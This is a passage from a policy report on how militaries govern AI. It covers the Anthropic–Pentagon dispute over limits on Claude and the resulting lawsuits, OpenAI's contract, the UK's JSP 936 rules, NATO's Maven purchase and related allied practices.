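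Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

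Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

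### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
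| What the risk includes | Sabotage or other subversion of a system | Also "manipulating" a product to deny its function |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

After the early rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

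Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a proper hearing and misapplied § 3252. Michael had set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely backed away from that claim. Lin also noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

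The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old models. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

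Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

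The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. If Lin is right, the Pentagon punished a critic, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary contract terms. If the appeals court is right, a supplier can lose its place in the whole military supply chain for openly insisting on a limit, even with good intentions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20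 November.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is that Anthropic isn't democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out Anthropic's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, and a company with admirable limits today could have new owners in five years.

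There is also a practical argument against supplier limits, because a commander who plans an operation around software needs to know it will be available. If five suppliers each wrote their own definition of "autonomous warfare", staff would have to check five sets of terms during a crisis. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but even a rarely used exception procedure would worry a planner.

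In the negotiations, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Agencies hold enormous amounts of information about Americans, and until recently few had the staff to search and combine it all. A model can do much of that work cheaply, which removes a practical limit on surveillance without changing the legal ones. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, similarly argued to the D.C. Circuit that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI tools applied to the government's huge data sets.

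Anthropic's argument about weapons was based on reliability. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer may not have, and the Pentagon is supposed to consider similar evidence under its "reliable" principle. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

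The Pentagon seems right that private companies are a poor long-term source of rules on the use of force. A usage policy covers only one company's product, so the Pentagon can get around it by switching to a rival. But if another supplier would accept its terms, the Pentagon could have let Anthropic's agreement end without calling the company a security risk. The D.C. Circuit explained that the Pentagon went further because it and its contractors were integrating Claude into the Pentagon's information systems, and Hegseth wanted a "clean break" without examining every contractor's use of it.

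The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

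### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published some of the contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Under the contract, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as requiring rigorous testing of AI before its use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems.

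This is a rare published example of a contract that refers to the Pentagon's policy on AI in weapons. The five principles don't appear in the quoted terms, but they may have influenced the contract through the directive.

The reference is also unusual because the duty falls mainly on the buyer. JAIC in its 2020 solicitation and the Defense Innovation Unit in its worksheets asked companies to show how they followed the principles. Because of this reference, a company might be able to complain that the Pentagon had not followed its own directive.

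However, the contract's limit on weapons may forbid very little unless some law or policy other than Directive 3000.09 requires "human control". The directive requires human judgment instead, and the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon can satisfy that requirement.

The two references to policy could also diverge over time. The testing clause cites the 2023 version of the directive, so OpenAI could argue that this version still applies after a revision. The sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", which the Pentagon can change.

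| | Pentagon policy | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed, after senior review unless exempt or waived | Lethal autonomous warfare barred | Barred only where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Left to existing law; not mentioned in the principles | Mass surveillance barred | Domestic surveillance of US persons barred |
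| What the company can see | – | No prompts or risk scores | OpenAI says it can verify compliance, partly with classifiers |

OpenAI seems to have obtained a limit on surveillance similar to Anthropic's. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces Safety-First AI Pact with US Department of War* (2026) reports that the agreement prohibits domestic surveillance of US persons, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. Outside readers have disagreed about how many loopholes the wording leaves and how a court would interpret it.

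OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It does not supply models without safety training or put them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. An armed drone searching a valley for tanks therefore could not carry an OpenAI model on board, whatever the contract said about human control. OpenAI also says it will run and update classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. This is hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic, because Michael warned in his memo of a supplier that could interfere with a model in use, yet OpenAI by its own account kept more technical involvement in the Pentagon's system than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

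What Google and xAI accepted is harder to establish. The Pentagon reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow use for all lawful purposes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. This suggests that Google and xAI had agreed or were willing to, but Hegseth was putting pressure on Anthropic at the time and, in the court's account, didn't name the vendors. If the Pentagon has followed its January strategy, both companies' current contracts should contain the clause. Either contract might also include a term like OpenAI's reference to the directive.

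### Did Pentagon policy already rule out the disputed uses?

A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither of the disputed uses and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, so it is puzzling that the department gave up a model it admired to avoid them.

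On autonomous weapons, Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the Pentagon had ever adopted. Directive 3000.09 allows these weapons after senior review, so the policy did not rule out the disputed use. The spokesman's statement was the weakest kind of policy instrument, and a successor could drop it without changing any document.

For surveillance, the answer depends on what "mass" covers. The law already forbids some kinds of surveillance of Americans, whatever a contract says. But Anthropic worried about collection and analysis that might be legal, which neither the 2020 principles nor the directive addresses. NSPM-11's later bar on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance added little.

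In the earlier example of the two armies, only the insincere one gave anything up by accepting a binding clause. By that logic, the Pentagon's refusal suggests that it wanted to keep the option of at least one of the uses. Autonomous weapons were probably one such use, given how much the Pentagon now plans to spend on autonomy. That does not necessarily mean it planned to put Claude in one soon.

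Even a sincere Pentagon could also have had reasons to refuse Anthropic's terms, which were unclear in some cases. They left open whether a supervised gun could shoot down crewed aircraft attacking a base, and whether tracing a foreign agent's contacts would count as mass surveillance if the search covered 50,000 Americans. Every contract has such problems, but here Anthropic could take its own interpretation to court or refuse to supply the next model. Accepting the terms would also have set a precedent for the Pentagon's other suppliers.

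The OpenAI agreement helps to separate these explanations, because the Pentagon accepted contractual limits within days of refusing Anthropic's. The limit on weapons refers to the Pentagon's own policy and the law, which it can interpret and partly rewrite. This suggests that the Pentagon objected mainly to someone else defining the limit. The surveillance term fits this explanation less well, because it appears close to what Anthropic wanted. Perhaps the wording gave the Pentagon more discretion, or relations with Anthropic had become so bad that the wording no longer mattered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California leaned towards the second possibility, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

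### Ending contracts under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 turned the dispute into general policy in June 2026. It directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell notes that the government can end these contracts for convenience or for default. If it ends a contract for convenience, it doesn't have to blame the company and normally pays for the work done. A termination for default treats the company as at fault, which can make it liable for extra costs and hurt its chances of winning other contracts.

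The rule also covers subcontractors, and agencies can grant only narrow, time-limited waivers, according to *Harden It or Ship It?*, a guide by the law firm Ward & Berry. A company that sells targeting software built on someone else's model could therefore lose its contract because of the model maker's conduct. That gives the company a strong reason to choose a supplier that sets no limits.

It is less clear whether a usage policy alone would count as such conduct. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to end AI programmes with "unauthorized corporate provisions". The policy Crowell quotes is narrower. It bars any company from having "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system, and other parts of the memorandum require government approval for such changes. Anthropic's policy gave it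 no technical means of doing these things, though a right to sue or to withhold updates might count as such a capability. OpenAI's classifiers could raise the same problem if they can block requests as well as flag them, unless the government has approved them.

The memorandum could also weaken the limits that the Pentagon did accept. Suppose OpenAI learned that officials had put its model into a semi-autonomous weapon system without the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires. Its contract appears to give it grounds to object. But its lawyers would know that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic after a dispute over limits, that an appeals court had upheld the exclusion, and that repeated objections might look like a "pattern of conduct". OpenAI would probably not object to a small breach, though it might still object to a serious one.

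## Has the United Kingdom turned its principles into rules?

The UK Ministry of Defence has written its principles into internal rules that cover nearly all its AI, from targeting software to personnel systems. The Pentagon has comparable rules only for particular subjects, such as operational testing and autonomous weapons. The British rules, published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) and usually called JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication), set out who is responsible for AI, the levels of approval and the evidence a project needs. The ministry has appointed people to these roles, but there seems to be no public example of a system that the rules delayed, restricted or stopped.

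### The Lords inquiry

The ministry published its principles in June 2022 and took almost two and a half years to issue JSP 936. Meanwhile, a House of Lords committee investigated AI in weapon systems. Its December 2023 report, "Proceed with Caution", called for proper democratic oversight of how the government develops and uses such weapons, and for an operational definition of autonomous weapons. Witnesses had told the committee that the ministry's procurement was too bureaucratic and lacked skill in software and data.

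The government replied in February 2024 that caution was already part of its whole approach, according to a summary in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. It declined to adopt a definition. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, it warned that adversaries might use AI unethically and said it was working with allies on norms for military AI. Its position has hardly changed since. When an MP asked in October 2026 how Britain was helping to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office listed resolutions, discussions and "practical risk-reduction measures", but no binding rules (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

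JSP 936 meets the Lords' request for oversight only indirectly. Senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions about AI risks. This evidence is meant to assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that the ministry uses AI responsibly, but members of Parliament don't receive it.

### "Must" and "should"

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible. The rules apply to object-recognition software in surveillance systems, algorithms for command and control, language models in personnel work, and tools that help planners choose a course of action. They exclude public search engines, predictive text and office tools where the risk is low. They would clearly cover the drone software from the earlier example and headquarters software like Maven, which doesn't need the Pentagon's senior review.

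The cover note slightly weakens the word "must". It describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. If the nature of AI makes a requirement impossible to meet, a team can adapt the rules to its project, but it must assess and manage the extra risk.

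JSP 936 doesn't list acceptable and unacceptable systems either. The ministry believes compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find an ethical way to deliver them. Teams therefore get plenty of help fixing doubtful projects but little encouragement to abandon them.

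### Who has to approve a system

Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that every AI project in the organisation has evidence that it is ethical and responsible. Once a year, the organisation's executive board must send a statement of AI ethical assurance to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The board must support the statement with evidence that an auditor could check.

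A project team must assess the ethical risk at the start, and again if the project changes enough to affect the overall risk. It considers the impact and likelihood of harm together, and the resulting grade determines who has to approve the system:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that acts for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
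| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision further down |

AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. If the risk is high enough to need a decision at the most senior level, the team must also refer the project to the ministry's AI policy unit.

Outsiders can't easily tell where one grade ends and the next begins. The assessment framework is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for AI developers made with the ministry's research laboratory. Companies have to ask their contact in the ministry or the laboratory for access.

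The grade also depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "working as intended". Suppose the drone software gives a wrong label to 1 vehicle in 20, and an operator is supposed to catch 95% of these mistakes. If the operator does, 1 vehicle in 400 ends up with a wrong label. If tired operators catch only half the mistakes, the figure is 1 in 40, ten times as high. A team that assumes its operators will perform as intended could give the project a moderate grade and keep the decision within the Army. The rule makes sense if somebody has measured how many mistakes operators catch, so approvers should probably ask for that measurement first.

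JSP 936 also requires the ministry to halt the development or deployment of any system that presents unacceptable ethical risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, until it can manage those risks. Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits, and keep it out until someone at the right level has reviewed it. These rules fill a gap in the British principles, which don't mention switching systems off.

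### Records and suppliers

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of AI | Assess and grade the ethical risk | Record why AI is better than existing technology, if the risk is major or higher |
| Data | Record where data came from; keep separate sets for training, testing and verification | Collect the verification data separately, where possible |
| Model information | Give users what they need to judge the risk | Include assumptions, known errors and weaknesses |
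| Testing | Cover all intended conditions and realistic edge cases; demonstrate safe behaviour outside them | Give evidence that the tests were sufficient |
| After fielding | Monitor the system's performance and surroundings | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| Suppliers | Demonstrate competence; justify confidence in third-party software | – |
| Contract terms | – | Consider access to data and algorithms; settle who owns them |

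The testing rule would matter most for the drone software. If the army plans to fly the drone in northern Europe, the team must test it in snow. The team could avoid this by declaring that the software is only for deserts in summer. But then it would have to show that the software behaves safely in other conditions the team could reasonably expect, and someone would have to monitor whether the drone was still flying in deserts.

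The row on contracts is the weakest. A team must document the origin of all training data, including the supplier's, but a contract term giving it access to that data is only something it "should" consider. A buyer who leaves that term out may be unable to get the records. The same can happen under the Pentagon's test manual.

The rules for foreign AI are stricter than those for contract terms. The responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign models and data meet British policy. This requirement became more important in August 2026, when Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). The ministry now has to find out, during a war, who collected and labelled those data.

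### Stronger than the American memos

JSP 936 is the same level of instrument as Directive 3000.09, and a higher one than the American memos of 2020 and 2021. Its main practical difference from the memos is that it assigns compulsory tasks to each project. When an American office couldn't name a requirement that matched the six tenets, it may not have broken any rule. A British team that starts work without an ethical risk assessment has missed a compulsory task, and an auditor could establish this by asking for the document.

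JSP 936 has some of the memos' weaknesses, though. It is internal policy, so courts and losing bidders have no obvious way to enforce it, and the ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament. It also doesn't specify a penalty for ignoring a requirement marked "must".

So far the British policy has survived a change of government better than the American one. Conservative ministers published the principles in 2022, and the ministry issued JSP 936, which repeats them word for word, four months after Labour won the July 2024 election. The British policy faced an easier test, though, because Labour doesn't seem to have objected to the principles.

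### The responsible officers' report

In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a summary of its organisations' first assurance statements. It lists 17 organisations that have nominated a responsible officer, from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. This is hard to compare with the Pentagon, where Oliverio reported three of ten posts filled, because those were specialist jobs, while the British officers are senior leaders who probably hold the title alongside another job. Some of the experts who support them also do so on top of their main work.

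JSP 936 has had some effect inside the ministry. It prompted several organisations to update their internal policies, and some have built its requirements into their existing checks. More than half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The policy updates are explicitly attributed to JSP 936, whereas much of the American evidence does not state what caused a change.

The ministry wrote this report about itself, however, and parts of it are promotional. It says that JSP 936 has made the ministry "a leader" in responsible AI, but two pages later describes the work as "at a formative stage". The report's admissions of difficulty are more believable. A shortage of qualified people was the most significant challenge in all the statements, which suggests that the ministry had not solved the problem the Lords heard about in 2023. Organisations also reported "a pressing need for more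 consistent contract terms", as one would expect when the rules on contracts use only the word "should".

The report doesn't give the number of systems that received each risk grade, the amount the ministry spends on this work, or any information on whether projects were refused or delayed. It refers to "the report's recommendations" without listing them. Auditors would learn much more by picking ten systems and asking for their risk assessments. A House of Commons report has examined the ministry's AI capacity and expertise, but that is a different question from whether project teams follow JSP 936.

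Outside research has the same limitation. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) review the requirements of JSP 936 to examine the practical difficulties of applying it. Like Lugo and Davis in the United States, they study a document and not what buyers did with it.

In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (2026) reported in November that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify the output of AI tools. This is a small piece of evidence about daily practice, obtained through a freedom of information request. JSP 936 requires documents that staff produce with AI to say so. The lack of a central record doesn't breach this rule, because each document could carry its own label and low-risk office tools are exempt. But without a central record, the ministry would struggle to find out how often staff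 comply.

### What suppliers do

Some suppliers have started to prepare for the rules. NOVA (2026), a compliance file for a software product of the same name, is written for the ministry's procurement teams, responsible officers and large contractors. It names a responsible person and sets limits on the product, including a ban on processing secret material. It also rates the product's overall risk as moderate, the grade at which the buying organisation can approve a system itself. But the file is partly a sales document, and JSP 936 requires a separate rating for each use.

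The ministry encourages companies to prepare records of their ethical work in advance. *The UK's AI Principles*, a training card for defence developers, describes proof of this work as a "selling point" and says a product needs it to be "considered viable" for British defence. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for developers and suppliers, which the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important sign of what evidence the ministry expects. If enough companies prepare these records, buyers will get better information even where their contracts are weak. Public sources don't show whether any company has lost a bid because it lacked them.

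### The ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including some critics. It had met ten times by October 2025, or two or three times a year. The ministry says the panel was "instrumental" in developing the principles, advised on the 2022 AI strategy, and has reviewed draft policies and real cases.

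At the meeting recorded in the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, two of the front-runners, described how they were putting JSP 936 into practice six months before its publication. Officials asked for advice on this work "rather than taking feedback on the text" at that stage. The minutes also record the point that "Responsible AI is not free", because training, skills and technical checks all need money.

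The panel has probably had more influence on policy than on purchases. It isn't one of the approval levels in JSP 936, so a project can go ahead without its agreement, and there is no public case of its advice changing or stopping a project. The Lords committee had wanted the panel to be more transparent. The published minutes help, but they don't show which advice the ministry rejected.

### ASGARD

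ASGARD, the British Army's flagship targeting programme, is a good test of the rules in JSP 936 because the ministry announced the programme in October 2024, a month before it published the rules. ASGARD is supposed to help soldiers find and strike targets faster and at greater distances.

The ministry buys most of ASGARD through a framework, in which it first selects a group of suppliers and then assigns them specific work. The UK Ministry of Defence's May 2025 notice, *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAfD) Open Framework*, calls the framework the "main substantive delivery mechanism" for the programme. The framework is worth up to £900 million over four years, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out 900m framework for AI decision tools*. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies, including Anduril, Helsing, QinetiQ and Deloitte, to work on the "decide" stage of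 targeting, between detecting a target and attacking it.

JSP 936 explicitly covers decision-support software, and software that helps choose targets would presumably get special attention. If the ministry has followed its rules, it should have an ethical risk assessment for each use, approval at the level that matches the risk, evidence that the suppliers are competent, and a record of where their data came from. None of these documents appears to be public. Computer Weekly asked the ministry what it was doing to prevent greater civilian casualties and a loss of accountability, and got no reply.

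This silence doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. The ministry has good reason to keep a full assessment secret, but it could publish the risk grade and the level of approval without revealing much. The public would then at least know whether a senior official or minister had approved the software, or only the Army.

The ministry's policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls this wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a fair criticism of the public policy. Inside the ministry the phrase should have a definite meaning, because JSP 936 requires each project to state, for every agreed use of the system, where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The statement for ASGARD would show whether the criticism holds there, but the public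 can't read it.

The framework could also have made up for the weak rule on contracts. A clause in its terms on access to training data could have bound all 26 companies at once. Without one, officials have to negotiate access for each piece of work. The ministry was able to set common conditions. In August 2025 it changed the competition so that each supplier could bid for at most two of the five categories of work, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025) records.

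### Pressure for speed

ASGARD's schedule is part of a wider push for speed. The government has promised a first version of its Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a think-tank study from November 2026, finds that the project has made significant progress. It recommends balancing assurance with operational pace and adding skilled staff to the organisations that design, check and run the system. The responsible officers asked for the same kind of staff, who are scarce.

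The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a June 2026 letter to all staff from the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the ministry's other leaders. They announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, whose work includes intelligence analysis, planning and swarms of uncrewed systems. The letter shares much with Hegseth's January strategy, including the aim of getting frontier models to users as soon as possible. But it also says the ministry must apply AI "responsibly and ethically", and it doesn't attack earlier policy or set up a board to waive rules.

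The letter never mentions JSP 936. The last of 11 actions under "People and Culture" is to "develop MOD's legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", which could mean improving the existing rules or replacing them. A project manager who relied only on this letter for the ministry's AI policy would know that leaders wanted speed, but not that a risk assessment was compulsory.

The leaders also plan to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". If they succeed, the ministry could test more thoroughly without slowing down, and would depend less on what suppliers choose to disclose. The goal is very ambitious, since even the drone software needs different tests for deserts and snow.

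Cole and Wilkinson urged Andy Burnham's new government in October 2026 to invest in safeguards such as "mandatory testing and transparency around implementation". JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so their request suggests that they either want something stronger than internal policy or doubt that the present rules are working. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026. A new version, if published, would show whether access to training data has become a "must" and whether any present requirement has been weakened to a "should".

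## What have NATO and other states done with their principles?

NATO can't impose rules like Britain's JSP 936 on its members, which own nearly all of the alliance's weapons and write their own rules for them. Its six principles can therefore be little more than advice for national purchases. NATO also buys some systems for its own headquarters, commands and agencies (the NATO Enterprise), and the principles could be binding for those purchases.

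### A review board and a missing standard

In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, to turn the principles into practical tools. Under the board's published terms, people who run AI projects in the NATO Enterprise are to assess their own projects periodically against the principles. The Enterprise also has to comply with a certification standard, "once issued". Member countries can use the board's tools if they wish. The terms require the board not to "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

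NATO planned a process standard, which covers how a team works, not how well its product performs. For the drone software, an assessor might ask whether the company had recorded its data sources and tested in the places where the army would fly, but the standard wouldn't set a minimum detection rate in snow. Such a standard could still be useful in contracts, like the certificate that the Pentagon's partner in its 2021 procurement pilot was working on.

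The board first met on 7 February 2023. The standard was due by the end of that year, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), but NATO doesn't seem to have published it. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO wrote that it still needed to understand the available testers and certification bodies better before it could recommend best practice. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page updated on 30 November, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion. Slides from a NATO presentation (2026) list a "Certification Standards Framework", so some version may exist inside the alliance.

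In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who directed Responsible AI at the Pentagon, said his team had "co-developed" a NATO version of its voluntary toolkit and matched it to NATO's principles. The NATO version isn't public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, and there is no public account of who uses it. Johnson hoped that if allies aligned their checks, one country could accept a model that another had certified without repeating the whole process.

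That would require allies to document their models in similar ways, and in intelligence they apparently don't. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, called for agreed standards on how members train and document AI models. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports his example of two countries whose models learned from differently labelled images and give a commander contradictory reports, with no agreed basis for choosing between them. Lynch was speaking about satellite images and maps, so other parts of NATO may be better organised. But the allies agreed on "explainability and traceability" in 2021, and common model documentation is close to the least that principle could require.

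### Maven Smart System NATO

The best test of whether the principles affect NATO's own buying is its purchase of Palantir's Maven, a version of the targeting software that American forces used in Iran. NATO bought it for its operational command after the principles and the review board were in place. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) and Palantir finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO outlined the requirement, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The deal was reportedly worth €480 million.

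NATO acquired Palantir's Maven in six months. An analyst in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that "insane by defence standards", because buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years. NATO saved time partly by skipping a competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the allies agreed to buy from a single supplier, and that a NATO representative described the software as already "active and proven" in nine member countries.

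NATO may have learned more from nine countries' experience than it would have from a long trial, so its fast purchase wasn't necessarily careless. But a buyer with only one possible supplier can't compare bidders' records and has less leverage to demand training data.

In its announcement, NCIA promised that commanders would be able to use AI "safely and securely", but it didn't mention the six principles or the review board. Neither does the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), an account of how the system became fully operational on 22 June 2026. NATO officials did report several other checks:

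| Subject | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| Military requirements | NCIA confirmed in a letter that Maven met all of the operational command's requirements |
| Security | NATO's accreditation board cleared it for the classified network |
| Data standards | It complies with two NATO standards on labelling data for confidentiality |
| Exercises | Staff tested it for a year, including in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 |
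| The six principles | Nothing |

The last row doesn't mean that nobody assessed Maven against the principles. If the project's owners followed the board's terms, they should have written at least one self-assessment by now. NATO could publish a summary without revealing anything about targets, as it did with the security accreditation.

One assessment at the time of purchase wouldn't be enough anyway. NATO's Maven team built and deployed more than 50 applications on the system during 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The system can also run models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and NATO plans to add others. An assessment in March 2025 would be of little use in judging a targeting application added that November.

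NATO currently prioritises speed. In June 2025 its leaders endorsed a plan to adopt new technology within at most 24 months, partly by accepting more risk. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* praises the Maven team for its "record speed" and overcoming "bureaucratic complexities". The review board is still on NATO's list of relevant bodies, but nobody has publicly described what it did about the alliance's best-known AI purchase.

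### What did change allied purchases

Some allies have been wary of Palantir, mainly because they don't want to depend on an American company. France and Germany reportedly opted out of NATO's Maven, and France built its own system, Arcadia, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a brief summary of a Euronews article. In October 2026 a Palantir executive said that neither the company nor the US government could switch NATO's system off.

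The Netherlands has chosen to develop a European system and keep using Palantir until it is ready. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), an internal decision note from June, lists three safeguards that are supposed to make this use responsible:

- only screened staff with Dutch nationality may work with the software
- all data stay under Dutch control in a private cloud
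- access is limited to metadata (data that describe other data)

These safeguards are specific, apply to a named product, and would be easy for an auditor to check. But none of them concerns how often the software is wrong, what its developers trained it on, or whether operators notice its mistakes. The Dutch Ministry of Defence explained the policy in terms of legal sovereignty, open standards and control of data. So a government that supports NATO's principles has attached firm conditions to targeting software, but apparently not because of those principles.

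### Australia's method and Athena AI

Australia's defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. Its five headings are responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and it includes practical tools such as a checklist and a matrix for tracking ethical risks. It drew on a workshop attended by more than 100 people from 45 organisations.

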